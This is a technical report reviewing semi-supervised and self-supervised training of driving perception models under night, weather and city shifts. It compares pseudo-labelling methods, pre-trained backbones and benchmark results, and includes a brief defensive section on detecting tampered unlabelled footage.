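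The filter is a separate network pre-trained on unlabelled images. Liu and colleagues trained it further on crops of the known objects, with pieces of background standing in for unknown ones. The filter measures how far a new object's features are from those of each known class. It ranked known objects ahead of unknown ones 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the best method built into the detector. It needs extra computing power only during training. *Online Open-set Semi-supervised Object Detection with Dual Competing Head* (2023) criticises the filter for learning only from labelled data, separately from the detector.

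When the filter removes the horse's box, the student trains on the horse as background, unless the region is also left out of the loss. These scores don't measure that drawback, which matters for a car because a horse mislabelled as a cow would at least give it a reason to brake. *Generalized Open-World Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2023) instead aims to detect such objects and label them "unknown". That seems a better goal for driving, provided that the detector doesn't also label many shadows and reflections "unknown".

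### Tampering with the unlabelled pool

Someone with access to the unlabelled footage could also alter it deliberately. Because the teacher labels this footage, an attacker could influence what the student learns without access to the human labels. If people never look at most of the footage, a small set of altered recordings could go unnoticed, and ordinary test scores might not change.

Engineers can reduce the risk by recording which vehicle and upload each file came from, storing a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), and limiting how much footage any one source can contribute. A checksum only detects changes made after it was stored, so they also need to inspect footage when it arrives. Reviewers can look at random samples, unusual groups of near-identical images, and frames on which two separately trained teacher models disagree.

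A random sample must be large to be likely to catch a small amount of tampering. If 0.1% of frames are altered, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one altered frame, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Reviewers may still miss an altered frame because it can look normal. Engineers can therefore also train one model with each new source and one without it, then compare the two on labelled images from a trusted collection, looking for changes in particular classes and places.

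## What happens when the unlabelled footage shows night, bad weather or another city?

Unlabelled footage of new conditions can help a model cope with them, but the teacher's pseudo-labels are also least reliable in those conditions. On SODA10M, where the labelled training images show only clear days in Shanghai, the best semi-supervised method nearly doubled the detector's score at night. In a broader test on wildlife photographs, medical images and other data, many methods did no better than ordinary supervised training, and some did much worse.

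### What different footage can correct

Suppose engineers have labelled footage of clear days in one city and want a detector to work there at night. They could add unlabelled footage of more clear days, of the city at night, or of something else, such as snowy country roads.

More unlabelled footage from clear days gives the student more examples of streets, vehicles and people in conditions that the teacher handles well. This can correct many of the errors caused by a shortage of labels, but daytime footage can't show the student how a pedestrian looks in headlights. Lilja, Wallin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Semi-Supervised Learning for Online Mapping*, trained a model to map the road around a car. With labels for 10% of the training drives in Argoverse 2, a dataset from US cities, the model scored 10.6 mIoU. Adding unlabelled drives from the same dataset raised the score to 36.7,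 close to the 40.2 the model reached with all the labels.

Footage of the city at night shows how darkness changes familiar shapes, and the student can learn this if the teacher labels enough night-time objects correctly. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues implies that nothing in unlabelled images distinguishes a dim post from a dim person if the two look alike, so the footage can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

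Unlabelled footage of snowy country roads matches neither the labelled data nor the city at night, where the model will be used. Training on it may make the backbone depend less on one city's colours and buildings. But the teacher will make mistakes on snow too, and the student will learn those mistakes without training on any footage of the city at night.

Most large unlabelled pools mix different conditions. The SODA10M pool includes both clear days and nights, so a result for the whole pool doesn't show which part of it helped.

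### Confident and wrong

A classifier usually computes its confidence from the gaps between its class scores z:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

This formula doesn't measure how familiar the image is. If a dark frame produces scores of 4 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for pedestrian, the confidence in "car" is 94%, even if the training data contained no dark frames. Pseudo-label training then raises the confidence further.

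Suppose a teacher model uses the same confidence threshold on day and night footage and keeps 100 predictions from each, with an average confidence of 0.9 in both sets. The teacher is well calibrated on the daytime footage, where 90 of the predictions are right. If only 60 are right at night, the threshold lets through 40 wrong pseudo-labels instead of 10, and the average confidence does not reflect the drop in accuracy.

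A stricter confidence threshold helps only if wrong predictions still tend to score lower than correct ones. Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, measured this on VisDA-2017, where the labelled images are computer renderings of objects and the unlabelled images are real photographs. Without a shift, a randomly chosen correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. With the shift, this fell to 78%, so confidence was still informative but a weaker filter.

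The errors also favoured certain classes. Without a shift, the classes appeared among the pseudo-labels about as often as among the true labels. With the shift, four of the twelve classes rarely appeared at all. Liu and colleagues summarised the mismatch with the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |true share of class i − pseudo-label share of class i|.

Suppose 100 objects include 50 cars, 30 pedestrians and 20 cyclists, but 70 are pseudo-labelled as cars, 25 as pedestrians and 5 as cyclists. The distance between the two class distributions is ½ (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20. At least 20 pseudo-labels must be wrong, since there are 20 more "cars" than real cars. On VisDA-2017, the distance stayed at about 0.26 throughout training, while the error rate kept falling. If the distance stays there, at most about 74% of the pseudo-labels can be correct.

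Engineers can count the pseudo-labels in each class, but they don't know each class's true share of the objects in unlabelled footage. A drop in cyclist pseudo-labels might be a collapse, or the footage might contain fewer cyclists, as SODA10M's validation images do. Labelling a random sample of the new footage would help to tell the two apart, but people would need to label every object in it, including those the detector missed.

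### Steadier pseudo-labels

Liu and colleagues proposed using the labelled images to check the pseudo-labels. Their method trains a second classifier only on pseudo-labels from the new setting, then adjusts the shared features so that this classifier also does well on the original labelled images. They reasoned that wrong pseudo-labels should produce a classifier that fails on the labelled images. The method beat earlier ones on 23 of 25 tasks in object recognition and sentiment analysis. In driving, it could still miss an error confined to dark images, because a classifier can get those wrong while getting daytime images right.

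They also changed the penalty that many methods place on uncertain predictions. The usual penalty is entropy, which can push a wrong prediction so close to certainty that training no longer corrects it. Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of it, is

S_α = (1 − Σ p_i^α) / (α − 1),

and tends to ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. With two classes and α = 2, it pushes a prediction of 0.6 about as hard as ordinary entropy does, but a prediction of 0.99 less than half as hard. A nearly certain mistake therefore stays easier to reverse.

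Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, use the model's own history instead. Their model adapts to unlabelled images after its original training, without going back to the labelled data. For each image, the method keeps a tally of the classes predicted in earlier rounds. A round counts only if the model's confidence on that image was above its recent average, so the test still works if all confidences drift upwards. The training target then mixes the latest pseudo-label with the tally:

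target = (1 − m) × latest pseudo-label + m × tally.

Suppose an image of a cyclist has votes from six earlier rounds, five for "cyclist" and one for "pedestrian", and the latest prediction is "pedestrian". With m = 0.5, the target becomes 0.58 for pedestrian and 0.42 for cyclist. An ordinary pseudo-label would be 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist.

Joo and Klabjan prove that the chance of the tally's leading class being wrong is at most

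exp(−(Q/2) × (2p − 1 − ln 2p)),

where Q is the number of rounds that counted and p, which must exceed one half, is the average accuracy in those rounds. With 100 rounds, the bound is about 4% if p is 0.7 and 41% if p is 0.6. The proof assumes that errors in different rounds are independent once confidence is taken into account. That seems optimistic, since successive versions of one network tend to repeat their mistakes. If the model confidently calls the cyclist a pedestrian in most rounds, p is below one half and the tally reinforces the error.

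The reported gains over plain self-training were 8% for changes of domain and 16% for corrupted images, with better calibration and almost no extra computation. The theory again covers only classifiers, and a detector would also have to match bounding boxes between rounds.

### Mapping a new city

The clearest success in driving is online mapping, in which a car draws a local map from its own sensors. The model of Lilja and colleagues turns images from cameras around the car into a grid of 30-centimetre cells seen from above. The grid extends 45 metres ahead and behind and 15 metres to each side. The model estimates whether each cell contains a lane divider, a road edge or a pedestrian crossing.

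The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The student receives images with altered colours and a quarter of the picture blanked out, and training randomly removes half of its bird's-eye-view features. These alterations had the largest effect, raising the validation score from 21.3 to 34.3 mIoU with 10% of the labels. Filtering by confidence added little, and in one test, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered the score from 33.9 to 30.9.

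Because lane markings don't move, the teacher can also combine its predictions from nearby points along the drive and keep the most confident one for each cell. It then labels a distant crossing partly from a frame taken when the car was closer. This is similar to the video methods that reuse boxes from neighbouring frames, but it needs no tracking. It would not work unchanged for pedestrians, who may have moved by the next frame.

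For each new city, Lilja and colleagues compared three models: one trained only on labels from other cities, one trained on those labels and unlabelled drives from the new city, and one that also had the new city's labels. The unlabelled drives did not include the test streets. The table shows mIoU. The first three rows are results on Argoverse 2, and the last is on nuScenes.

| New city | Labels from other cities only | Plus 50 unlabelled drives | Plus 100 | Plus 200 | With the new city's labels |
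|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 36.3 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.7 | 41.2 |
| Miami | 34.5 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| Other cities, with labels from Pittsburgh and Miami | 33.6 | 35.5 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| Singapore, with labels from Boston | 11.1 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 27.0 |

Unlabelled drives closed about 90% of the gap to full labelling in Pittsburgh, 70% in Miami and 40% in Singapore. In Pittsburgh, the gap shrank from 4.9 points to 0.5, and most of that reduction came from the first 50 drives. The remaining half point is smaller than the variation between repeated runs in another Argoverse 2 experiment in the paper (a standard deviation of 0.7), so it doesn't show how close the two models are.

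The gain was largest in Singapore, at 6.6 points, but the model still scored far below one trained with local labels. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, and a teacher model trained in Boston starts from a very low score there. Lilja and colleagues attribute the difference to a wider gap between Boston and Singapore than between the US cities.

The main paper and the supplement report the same city results, but some details differ. The abstract gives the 6.6-point gain for Singapore, which took 200 drives, while the main text describes the 5.9-point gain from 100 drives. The abstract puts the remaining gap on Argoverse 2 with 10% of the labels at 3.4 points, and the main text puts it at 3.5. According to the main text, combining more than two extra viewpoints brought no benefit, but a supplementary table shows four doing slightly better than two (35.0 against 34.6) and six much worse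 (30.2).

### Day and night on SODA10M

Lane markings are the same kind of object in every city, and a map can combine information from several frames. SODA10M is a harder test because a detector trained on daytime labels has to find moving objects at night in single frames. Han and colleagues compared two semi-supervised methods with MoCo, a contrastive form of self-supervised pre-training.

| Training | Unlabelled driving images | mAP by day | mAP at night |
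|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 43.1 | 21.1 |
| MoCo on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs | None | 44.2 | 22.0 |
| MoCo on SODA10M | 5 million | 43.8 | 22.7 |
| STAC | 1 million | 45.3 | 28.2 |
| Unbiased Teacher | 1 million | 47.7 | 39.7 |

Unbiased Teacher reduced the difference between day and night scores from 22 points to 8. For cars on clear city streets at night, the score rose from 36.3 to 65.3. Pre-training on driving images also helped more at night than by day, but the gain was only 1.6 points, even though it used five times as many unlabelled images as Unbiased Teacher and about three times as much computing. The pre-trained detector still learned to find objects only from daytime labels, while Unbiased Teacher trained directly on pseudo-labels for night images.

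The average doesn't show that, by day, Unbiased Teacher was worse than labels alone at finding cars on rainy city streets (55.3 against 56.6) and on overcast highways (62.0 against 65.9). STAC improved on both. Han and colleagues don't explain the drops. A teacher trained only on labels from clear city streets may do poorly in these conditions, but it should then do poorly at night too.

Detection improved much less for pedestrians than for vehicles. Over the whole validation set, Unbiased Teacher raised the score for cars from 58.3 to 67.9 and for trams from 41.3 to 55.2, but for pedestrians only from 31.0 to 33.8, while STAC reached 35.7 for pedestrians. The results for separate combinations of road and weather cover only cars, so the large gain at night may not extend to pedestrians, for whom it would matter most.

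With plain pseudo-labels, the overall score rose from 37.9 to 39.9 when 100,000 unlabelled images were used, but fell to 38.5 with 500,000. Han and colleagues attributed the drop to noise.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the detector trained on labels alone. Its main image alterations were random cropping and resizing, whereas Unbiased Teacher also changes colours and blurs images. Some of the gain at night could come from the colour changes and blurring, which don't require unlabelled images. Longer training explains little of the gain, since doubling the length of supervised training added only 0.8 points overall.

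### From clear weather to fog, snow, rain and darkness

Segmentation researchers often use Cityscapes as the labelled clear-weather data and ACDC, another set of street scenes, as the adverse-weather target. ACDC has 4,006 images, divided evenly between night, fog, rain and snow. In this setting, 1,600 are used for training without labels, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

Masked image consistency (MIC), a method from 2023, uses the usual teacher and student. The teacher labels a complete target image. The student receives the same image with random squares blanked out and is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels for the whole image. It can label the blanked-out squares only from context. For example, a white strip between a road and a row of houses is probably a pavement, even if snow hides its surface. MIC combines this with ordinary training on Cityscapes labels and on composites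 of images from both datasets.

In *ICM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) gave MIC a newer backbone, DINOv3, pre-trained on a vast number of web images. The model still confused sky with road in fog and snow, so they added a step for eight classes without a definite shape, such as road, pavement, vegetation and sky. This step divides the image into 64 patches and finds those where the teacher's two most likely classes have similar probabilities. It then covers these patches with pixels from more certain patches of the same class, and trains the student to give the same answer for the original and altered images.

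The table shows IoU on the ACDC test images for the original MIC, WA2Net (the best earlier method in the comparison, from 2025) and ICM with the DINOv3 backbone.

| Class | MIC | WA2Net | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 90.8 | 94.5 | 90.2 |
| Pavement | 67.1 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| Building | 89.2 | 91.6 | 86.9 |
| Wall | 54.5 | 61.9 | 68.1 |
| Fence | 40.5 | 47.6 | 54.3 |
| Pole | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
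| Traffic light | 62.0 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Traffic sign | 68.4 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Vegetation | 76.3 | 79.2 | 78.1 |
| Terrain | 61.8 | 64.0 | 70.4 |
| Sky | 87.0 | 95.6 | 77.4 |
| Person | 71.3 | 72.8 | 77.2 |
| Rider | 49.4 | 50.2 | 60.4 |
| Car | 89.7 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Truck | 75.7 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| Bus | 86.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| Train | 89.1 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| Motorcycle | 56.9 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| Bicycle | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.2 |
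| Mean (mIoU) | 70.4 | 73.8 | 75.7 |

The gains for people and riders are good for safety. But although the model has the best average score, it scores almost 10 points below the original MIC and 18 below WA2Net on sky, one of the classes that the new step targets. Its scores for road and building are also lower.

Much of the improvement over MIC comes from the backbone. Li and colleagues put the gain from their step at 1.3 to 2.0 points when both models use DINOv3. MIC with DINOv3 must therefore score about 74, and the backbone accounts for 3.3 to 4.0 of the 5.3-point improvement.

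In a separate experiment without MIC, applying the patch-copying step only to the clear-weather images raised mIoU by 0.4 points, less than the spread between runs. Applying it only to the adverse-weather images raised mIoU by 1.6 points, and applying it to both raised it by 1.9. This suggests that most of the gain came from the adverse-weather images, which match the conditions of use. The experiment doesn't directly test unlabelled clear-weather footage, because the clear-weather images already had labels.

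The method still relies on the model's confidence, because it weights the pseudo-labels by the share of pixels in the target image that pass a confidence threshold. The pseudo-labels get little weight in an image where fog makes the model uncertain, but they keep most of their weight if the model confidently mistakes a bank of fog for road. Li and colleagues report that most of the improvement comes from fog and snow, and suspect that the method is less effective in severe darkness. The class scores combine all four conditions, so the 77.2 for people is weak evidence of how well the model recognises people at night.

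### The results from WILDS 2.0

Unlabelled data from the target setting has helped less reliably outside driving. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, farms or countries, and ran over 600 experiments. Most methods did not beat ordinary supervised training, and the only clear successes were on tumour and satellite images.

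The table shows four of the datasets. Noisy Student fully trains a teacher model before using it to label data, and updates the labels only a few times. SwAV is a self-supervised pre-training method. Each row has its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Source of the unlabelled images | Labels only | Plain pseudo-labels | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
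| Tumours in tissue slides | The new hospital | 82.0 | 67.7 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use in satellite images | The later years used for testing | 34.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Cameras outside both training and test sets | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wheat heads in fields | The new fields | 50.5 | 42.7 | 49.3 | Not tested |

On the tumour images, plain pseudo-labels slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals, from 90.6% to 91.3%, but lowered it at the new hospital from 82.0% to 67.7%. A team that tested only on images from the familiar hospitals would have concluded that the pseudo-labels helped. Results at the new hospital varied by seven or eight points between runs, but the average drop was larger, at 14.3 points.

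Even the successes fell well short of training on true labels. On satellite images, training on the true labels of the additional images raised the model's score by 24 points, to 58.7. Noisy Student raised it by 3 points, about an eighth of that gain. The equivalent share in Pittsburgh was nine-tenths.

### Why the driving results look better

The camera-trap images, which came from 3,215 additional cameras, are the clearest case of unlabelled footage from neither the labelled conditions nor the conditions of use. No method that used them improved on supervised training. In the driving experiments, the unlabelled data always included the test conditions. This difference can't fully explain the camera-trap result, because pseudo-labels also failed on the new hospital's own images and on the new wheat fields.

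The supervised models in WILDS 2.0 were stronger baselines than the detector trained on SODA10M's labels alone, which was not trained on images with altered colours. For image classification, Sagawa and colleagues trained the supervised models with the same image alterations as the other methods. On the tumour images, this alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. If only the other methods had used the alterations, part of that gain would have looked like a benefit of unlabelled data.

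The quality of the first pseudo-labels also seems to matter. FixMatch, which creates pseudo-labels from the first training step, scored 71.0% at the new hospital, 16 points below Noisy Student. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly changing pseudo-labels might hurt generalisation. Unbiased Teacher also updates its pseudo-labels constantly, but only after an initial period of training on human labels. Lilja and colleagues gradually increase the weight of the pseudo-labels over the first third of training.

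The wheat results are weaker evidence about driving than they appear, even though the task is detection. Sagawa and colleagues left out the image alterations in the wheat experiments because cropping can remove an object while its label remains. Modern methods for training driving detectors adjust the boxes along with the image, or use alterations that leave the boxes in place, so their student models train on harder versions of the images than the wheat detectors did.

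Driving scenes also resemble each other more than photographs from different camera traps do. The road is usually at the bottom of the image and the sky at the top, and in the mapping experiments the cameras stayed the same within each dataset. The scores differ too, because the satellite score is the accuracy in the worst region, while the driving papers mostly report averages, which can hide a loss on one group.

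Engineers can rarely separate these explanations using real footage, but in a simulator they can change one condition at a time. SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset from 2022, varies the time of day, cloud, rain and fog in gradual steps, which would help engineers find the point at which pseudo-labels start to do harm. Rendered fog differs from fog on a real lens, however, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that a method that works on one kind of shift may not work on another.

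### Choosing settings without target labels

A semi-supervised method adds settings such as the confidence threshold, the weight of the pseudo-labels and the strength of the image alterations. Sagawa and colleagues found that such settings could significantly change the results under distribution shift. They chose the settings using labelled data from places in neither the training set nor the test set, as a team would have to do before it had labels from its new city.

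Some of the driving results benefited from tuning on labelled data. Li and colleagues trained without target labels, but they tuned their settings and chose their method using ACDC's 406 labelled validation images, which show the same kinds of weather as the test images. Lilja and colleagues tuned their settings on labelled Argoverse 2 drives and changed only the learning rate and weight decay for nuScenes. Singapore is therefore a stricter test of those settings than Pittsburgh, and it is also where unlabelled footage closed the smallest share of the gap. Han and colleagues mostly kept each method's default settings, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gain at night.

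A team can label a few hundred frames from the new conditions for tuning, but it should then count them as part of the method's labelled data and give the supervised baseline the same frames to train on. With ACDC, the baseline would train on 406 labelled images of night, fog, rain and snow as well as the 2,975 from Cityscapes, which might considerably narrow the advantage of the unlabelled footage.

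## How robust are models pre-trained on unlabelled images and video?

Pre-trained backbones can keep most of their accuracy when weather and lighting change, but whether they do depends on the training signal and on what engineers do to the backbone afterwards. In one 2026 test, driving planners built on a frozen DINOv3 backbone lost at most 1% of their score when an image generator changed the look of the same streets. In another, segmentation with the older DINOv2 scored a third to nearly a half lower at night than on clear days.

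Self-supervised pre-training uses no labels to mark a pedestrian as more important than a cloud. The backbone retains information that helps it match the pre-training targets and can discard other information.

### Four training signals

An unlabelled frame shows a wet street at dusk, with a red traffic light and a pedestrian at the kerb. A typical modern backbone cuts the frame into square patches, 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called its features.

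Contrastive learning often uses the loss

loss = −ln [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))],

where s₊ is the similarity between the features of two altered copies of the frame, each s₋ is the similarity to another image, and τ is a scaling constant. The model lowers the loss by ignoring whatever the alterations change. If they change colours, it learns to ignore the orange cast of dusk, which helps, but it may also lose the difference between a red light and a green one. Cropping carries a similar risk. If one crop contains the pedestrian and the other only the shop behind her, matching the two rewards features that leave her out.

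Unlike contrastive learning, the DINO family does not compare each image with other images. A student network receives one altered view of an image and learns to match a teacher's features for another view. The teacher is a moving average of the student, as in Unbiased Teacher, but it produces features instead of boxes. Both networks could match perfectly by giving every image the same features, so these methods need an extra rule to prevent that. Lang, Braun and Valada (2026) note in *Mask What Matters* that DINOv2 added ideas from masked prediction and that DINOv3 improved the features of individual patches. These changes matter for small objects because matching a small crop to a whole street favours features that describe "city street" over those that describe "person at the kerb". Training targets for individual patches help to counter that. In other respects, the model learns to ignore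 the same things as in contrastive learning, plus any detail missing from the teacher's features.

In masked pixel prediction, the network receives only some patches of an image and predicts the rest. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. The network has to reproduce colour and brightness, including the effects of shadows, rain and dusk, so its features may change more with the weather. It can still neglect small, rare objects. If the mask covers a whole pedestrian, the visible patches may give no sign of her. If one in a hundred such gaps hides a person, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an average weighted 99% towards empty pavement. A distant pedestrian also covers so few pixels that predicting them wrongly barely affects the loss.

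V-JEPA predicts the features of hidden patches in video instead of their pixels. A target network processes the whole clip, a student processes only the visible patches, and a small predictor estimates the target network's features at the hidden positions. In the driving version by Lang and colleagues, the loss is

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + 0.1 × max(0, 1 − std(ẑ)),

where z is the target features, ẑ is the prediction, and std is the standard deviation. The second term penalises predictions that are all nearly the same. Lang and colleagues argue that this suits driving because the network can ignore shadows and weather that say little about the scene. But a wet sheen on the road also tells a driver to brake earlier. The network can lower its loss by dropping details that are hard to predict, too. That is harmless for leaves moving in the wind, but a child running out from between parked cars is just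 as hard to predict.

### Hiding less of what moves

V-JEPA normally hides blocks of the video at random. Lang and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Freiburg argue that pedestrians, vehicles and lane boundaries take up small regions but matter most, and that random masking treats them the same as static background. Their V-JEPA4A changes only the masking.

The new rule compares the first two frames of a clip. Software estimates how each pixel moved between them, shifts the first frame to line up with the second, and subtracts one from the other. The shift should cancel the apparent motion of the road and buildings, leaving mostly objects that moved on their own. The software drops weak differences and averages the rest over each patch. Patches whose average is above a fifth of the maximum count as foreground.

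The mask hides each foreground patch with a probability of 0.3. For the background, it uses

p = (0.6 − 0.3α) / (1 − α),

where α is the share of foreground patches, so that it hides 60% of all patches on average. If a tenth of the patches are foreground, p is about 0.63. A foreground patch showing a crossing pedestrian then stays visible 70% of the time, compared with 40% under random masking at the same overall ratio. It is also a prediction target half as often. The rule therefore gives her more weight as context and less as something to predict.

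The rule leaves out some of the things it is meant to protect. Lane markings and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb don't move on their own, so the subtraction should remove them. The mask also stays the same for all eight frames, about four seconds of driving, so it offers no special protection to someone who walks into view in the third frame. Lang and colleagues tried edge-based masks, which should pick out lane markings better, but these did no better than random masks on segmentation (48.2 against 48.4 mIoU).

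They trained on about 220 hours of public driving video, then froze each backbone and tested it on three driving datasets. For segmentation and depth, they trained a small decoder on top. The tracking test counts identity switches, which happen when a tracker confuses one object with another between frames. "Base" and "Large" are standard backbone sizes of roughly 90 million and 300 million parameters.

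| Pre-training | Size | Cityscapes, mIoU | KITTI, depth error in metres | BDD100K, identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original V-JEPA | Large | 68.2 | 4.58 | 12,002 |
| Driving video, random masks | Base | 48.4 | 6.90 | 10,047 |
| V-JEPA4A | Base | 64.6 | 4.52 | 9,134 |
| V-JEPA4A, 12-frame clips | Base | 69.3 | 3.97 | 9,205 |
| DINOv2 | Large | 69.3 | 3.57 | 10,283 |
| DINOv3 | Large | 72.0 | 4.10 | 9,877 |
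| Driving video, random masks, DINOv3 as target network | Large | 51.9 | 4.24 | 9,906 |
| V-JEPA4A, DINOv3 as target network | Large | 73.2 | 3.75 | 9,018 |

The 25% reduction in identity switches reported in the abstract is relative to the original V-JEPA, which uses random masking but also differs in training video and image resolution. Compared with random masking on the same driving video, the reduction is 9%. The best segmentation score, 73.2 mIoU, requires a frozen DINOv3 as the target network, and DINOv3 alone already reaches 72.0.

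With everything else equal, the new masks raised the segmentation score by 16 points, a much larger effect than on tracking. But segmentation was also very sensitive to the share of patches hidden. Hiding 50% instead of 60% raised its score from 64.6 to 73.1, while tracking and depth got worse. So the 16-point gain may not carry over to other settings.

Lang and colleagues also connected the backbones to a language model that answers questions about driving. On questions about running a red light, accuracy was 62.4% with the new masks and 31.7% with random ones.

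The tracking test uses human-drawn boxes, so it includes pedestrians that a detector would miss. None of the results separate day from night or dry weather from rain. V-JEPA4A is therefore evidence that masks affect what a backbone learns from driving video, but it does not yet show that the backbone is robust to distribution shift.

### The labels behind "label-free" training

Strong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, describe their method, LFG, as label-free. It trains on about two million samples of YouTube driving video, without camera positions, lidar or human labels for those clips. Its targets come from other trained models:

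| What LFG predicts | Source of the targets |
|---|---|
| 3D position of each pixel, camera movement and confidence | π³, a model that reconstructs scenes from images |
| Seven classes, such as road, vehicle and pedestrian | SegFormer, trained on Cityscapes labels |
| Which objects are moving | Grounded SAM2 for outlines, CoTracker3 for tracking, π³ for distance |

LFG uses human labels through SegFormer, and its image backbone starts from DINOv2. By this report's definitions, LFG is closer to training on pseudo-labels than to self-supervised pre-training. Strong and colleagues also write that their method is not self-supervised in the way other work is.

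The student, LFG, has a harder task than its teachers because it receives only the first few frames of a sequence and has to predict the targets for the later ones as well, while the teachers process the whole sequence. On six-frame sequences from KITTI-360, a German street dataset, LFG scored 76.8 mIoU and SegFormer 67.7. Even on the last three frames, which only SegFormer received, LFG scored 75.1 and SegFormer 68.0.

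In one example, LFG also correctly predicted that a parked car was stationary, although the motion targets marked it as moving. But the procedure that makes these targets detects people and vehicles only in the first frame. It treats a pedestrian who appears later, or whom Grounded SAM2 misses, as part of the static scene. This is the same problem as a missing pseudo-label in detection.

Strong and colleagues then froze the backbone and trained a planner on different shares of NAVSIM's labelled driving data. The scores are out of 100.

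| Backbone or planner | Sensors | 1% of the data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFG | One camera | 66.3 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| LFG without segmentation and motion targets | One camera | 64.8 | 77.1 | 84.6 |
| π³ | One camera | 56.2 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| DINOv3 | One camera | 60.0 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | Three cameras and lidar | 64.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 |

The targets that rely on other people's labels help most in the middle column, where they add 4.3 points, compared with 0.6 when all the data is used. Doubling the amount of pre-training video also helps more when there is less planning data. It raises the score from 66.3 to 76.6 with 1% of the planning data but lowers it slightly, to 84.8, with all of it. LFG's main advantage is therefore that it needs less labelled data. DiffusionDrive, which trains all of its parts and has more sensors, still does better when data is plentiful. Most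 NAVSIM test scenes are also within a few metres of a training scene, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models would perform on new streets.

### The same streets with different weather

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the navdream test in *The Constant Eye* to separate the effect of weather from that of streets and traffic. They used Flux, an image generator, to produce ten edited versions of each of 2,304 NAVSIM scenes: heavy rain, heavy snow, sunrise, sunset, light dust, dappled light, digital noise, motion blur, the look of an old photograph and the look of a toy-like simulator. The road layout and the human driver's path stayed the same, so a lower score should be due to appearance.

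The score multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way and ignoring traffic lights by an average of measures such as progress and lane keeping. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of each of three planners. The first kept its original backbone. The second also trained on images in five of the altered styles. The third replaced the backbone with a frozen DINOv3 and trained on no altered images. All the tests used the other five styles, in scenes not used for the extra training.

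| Planner | Version | Original images | Altered images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Original backbone | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% |
| LTF | Trained on altered images | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.8% |
| LTF | Frozen DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive, cameras only | Original backbone | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% |
| DiffusionDrive, cameras only | Trained on altered images | 86.6 | 82.0 | 5.3% |
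| DiffusionDrive, cameras only | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | Original backbone | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | Trained on altered images | 87.9 | 85.2 | 3.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.7% |

The result holds for planners that work in different ways. LTF predicts one path directly, DiffusionDrive refines several noisy paths, and GTRS-Dense scores many candidate paths and picks the best. The result also suggests that training on five kinds of altered image only partly prepares a planner for five other kinds.

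These are planning scores on edited images, and a planner can follow the road correctly without detecting everyone beside it. If Flux blurred or erased a distant pedestrian who didn't affect the path, the score would not change. The ten styles do not include fog or full night. Wang and colleagues did not test an ordinary supervised backbone as large as DINOv3, so the main comparison can't separate the benefit of pre-training from the benefit of size.

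### DINOv2 in rain and at night

*LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (Jo, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2 on real drives from nuScenes. Jo and colleagues froze the backbone and trained a single linear layer to classify pixels from its features, using all the labels in the training set. This linear probe measures how much information the features already contain, since one layer can do little more than combine them. The table shows mIoU by condition for four sizes of DINOv2. The last column gives the night score after Jo and colleagues trained the backbone further with their method.

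| Size | Clear day | Rain by day | Night | Night, after lidar-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.5 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Base | 53.3 | 50.1 | 33.8 | 37.4 |
| Large | 54.2 | 52.8 | 36.5 | 42.0 |
| Giant | 55.8 | 53.9 | 37.6 | 43.0 |

DINOv2 loses only 1 to 4 points in rain but 18 to 23 at night. Traffic also differs between the night and day drives, so darkness may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result makes the lack of night images in navdream more important, because DINOv2, the older backbone, does worst at night.

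Jo and colleagues reasoned that lidar could supply better targets, because it provides its own light and works much the same in the dark. Their training has two stages. First, a lidar network learns to match DINOv2's features on data from clear days. Each laser point has a corresponding pixel, so the loss is the average distance between the two sets of features. Then the lidar network stays fixed while the image backbone learns to match its features on all the footage, including rain and night. If both networks work as intended, the image backbone produces similar features for the same pedestrian by day and at night.

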